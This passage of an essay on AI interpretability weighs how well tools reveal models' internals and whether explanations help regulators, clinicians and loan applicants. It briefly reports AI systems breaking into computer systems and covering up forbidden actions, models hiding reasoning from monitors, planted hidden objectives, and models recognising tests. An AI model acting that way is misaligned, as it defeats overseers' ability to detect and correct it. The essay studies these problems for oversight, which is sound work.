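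Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted secret stands out because it tends to show up in activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools' output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

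The test's designers acknowledge its limits. Predictors could only read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment. The test also covers behaviour that a change in the prompt can explain, and interpretability is most useful where there is no such change. Still, it is a bad sign if a tool adds nothing on questions with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, treats making such tools useful to AI investigators as an open problem.

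### Why Anthropic's team changed its aims

For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain networks completely by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Explaining networks completely had proved difficult, and translating activations into text was working better.

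Lindsey also explains why the team feels it cannot wait. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators may not be able to learn from the written record what led to such an action.

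Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on text-translation tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems fair, since in the experiments the tools often found nothing, though they sometimes found things that no other method did.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave up complete understanding as the goal and argued for testing methods on measurable tasks connected to safety. One reason was that a simple way of altering activations had worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's research on whether models recognise when they are being tested.

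Neither team has shown that complete explanation is impossible. They have decided that a regulator, or their own colleagues, will need partial answers sooner.

### Rival explanations of the same network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. If researchers test 10,000 features and each has a 1% chance of looking relevant by chance, they should expect about 100 false discoveries.

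*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with alternatives. Suppose an analyst can tell from the loan tool's activations, with 80% accuracy, whether an applicant was born abroad. If the analyst can do it with 76% accuracy when the weights are random, most of the information was passing through from the form, rather than coming from anything the tool had learned. Even the remaining four points would not show that the tool uses place of birth.

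A deeper difficulty is that several explanations can pass every test, as Hadad and colleagues' toy network showed. In an earlier 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Meloux and other colleagues trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Besides competing circuits, they found different interpretations of the same circuit, and different algorithms that each matched the network's internal states when they intervened on those states.

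Some of these rival explanations may be harmless. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if an applicant has a job and owns a home, and 0 otherwise. If one engineer reports that a 1 marks people who have both, and another that a 0 marks people who lack at least one, their reports are equivalent. A regulator has a problem only when explanations disagree about something that matters, such as whether the tool relies on income or on postcode. Income and postcode may be so closely correlated in the bank's past records that either explanation fits. Changing one while keeping the other fixed, and checking whether the tool's output changes, will often show which it relies on.

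Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks much of the apparent mess inside neural networks comes from faulty evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he re-examines an image-recognition network that had helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary design improvements that kept the size and training data the same. He blames the earlier confusion largely on design problems and weak tools, and believes people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

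testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises further evidence from Goodfire. In one type of language model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%. The post praises the work but regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to leading laboratories' models, whose designs are secret.

If Cammarata is right, engineers will have a much better starting point, but they will still have to explain how the neurons work together. Turner and colleagues point out that a large weight can connect two features that never occur together in practice, so anyone reading the weights would mistake it for an important connection.

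The text method's descriptions may also be fluent without reflecting the model's computation at all. The module that writes them can invent details. When it described a model completing a rhyme about a rabbit, it mentioned a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the text. People can catch that mistake by reading the prompt, but they can't check a false statement about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that statements recurring across several words were more reliable than isolated ones.

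Their best reply is an experiment on the same rhyme. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, turned the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The description must have captured something the model was using, although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

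### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Most experiments with users have tested simpler explanations than these, such as heatmaps that highlight part of an image. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI advice came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

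| Advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | up 2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary AI with heatmaps | up 4.4 points |
| Biased AI | down 11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | down 9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Most clinicians evidently missed this warning, since the small improvement in the last row could be due to chance.

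Explanations can also make people more confident without making them better judges. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. In a 2021 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the full workings of a simple model of flat prices could predict its output better than people who saw none. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, which may be because they had too much to look at.

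Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in 2023, when they asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind reliance on the system when the maze was hard and the explanation made the system's answer easier to check.

A loan applicant could easily check the statement "We recorded two house moves", because applicants know how often they have moved, but could do nothing with a report that a model's feature for financial instability had a strength of 5.

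### How a finding reaches an applicant

Suppose the vendor's engineers discover a feature in the loan tool that responds to signs of foreign birth, and find that turning it off lowers some applicants' risk scores. The vendor can now explain why those applicants did badly, which nobody could do before, but the applicants still can't. The research has turned opacity to all experts into relative opacity, and has initially widened the gap between what the vendor and the applicants understand.

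An engineer could testify about the feature in court. The applicant's lawyer would then need an expert who can question both the conclusion and the method, for instance by asking how often the method finds such features in random networks. If that expert cannot run the tool on the same weights, the court has to take much of the evidence on trust.

A certificate is less demanding for the applicant, but its value depends on how well the method behind it detects problems. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that detects one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result only lowers the inspector's estimate to about 17.5%. A certificate that did not state the detection rate could make people far more confident than the evidence justifies.

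A legal duty to explain the refusal would help only if the vendor passed its finding on to the bank. A vendor might prefer not to look inside the tool, since a record of what it found would help applicants prove that it knew about the discrimination. Courts and regulators can reduce that incentive by asking what the vendor could have found with published methods.

The gap will last longer if only developers have the tools. Anthropic has published its code for natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can at least study the method. The main stage of training an autoencoder for one open model took a day and a half on 16 powerful chips, which is within reach of a well-funded university. Outsiders cannot do the same for Claude without Anthropic's permission, because they do not have Claude's activations.

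In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about buying the company or forming a partnership. A purchase could give OpenAI's engineers better tools, but could also leave independent auditors relying on a supplier owned by one of the companies they examine.

### Understanding, or trust in another instrument

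Philosophers disagree about whether interpretability tools remove essential opacity, which Humphreys defines as opacity that comes from the limits of the knower. Zednik treats those limits as practical ones of time, money and computing power. A method that uses these resources more efficiently can therefore reveal what was previously impossible to know, although some systems may remain opaque even to the best methods.

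*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen 2023) gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, so they trust colleagues who can take responsibility for it. They may also rely on an instrument they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and answers for it. Koskinen argues that opaque AI systems break this arrangement because nobody fully understands how they reach their results, and a machine cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

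A natural language autoencoder explains one language model with two more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the module writing the descriptions is itself a black box and might infer things that the activation does not contain. A sparse autoencoder is much simpler, but a person or, often, another AI system still has to name its features.

Schliesser sees a similar pattern in government, where officials who cannot follow everything that happens under them appoint specialists and auditors, whose work then becomes hard for others to follow. He expects language models to speed this up. On this view, interpretability adds another layer of experts and machines between the public and the decision.

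The objection has less force when people can check a tool's suggestion without using the tool. Once researchers had found the faulty translations in the training data, it no longer mattered whether the tool whose descriptions had pointed to them was reliable. Nobody had surveyed all the model's steps, so it remained essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, but the engineers had a good explanation of why it was replying in Russian. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, however. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases, including this one, and found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

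Koskinen's worry is harder to answer when no independent check exists, as with a model's unspoken recognition that it is taking a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test questions more realistic, signs of recognition became less common or stayed about the same. When they altered activations to strengthen or weaken the recognition, the signs changed in the expected direction. These results indicate that the method measures something related to recognition, but they don't show whether its percentages are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are not calibrated, and in one test the method found less recognition than the model had openly written down.

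Scientists came to trust thermometers partly by comparing kinds that worked on different principles. Interpretability researchers can already make some comparisons of this sort. In the rigged-tool case, the attribution graph and the written descriptions both indicated that the model had used its own answer. That agreement counts as evidence even if neither method is transparent, provided they would not both make the same mistake. Koskinen's other condition, a trustworthy person who takes responsibility for the instrument, is harder to meet as long as the people who know these methods best usually work for the company whose model they are examining.
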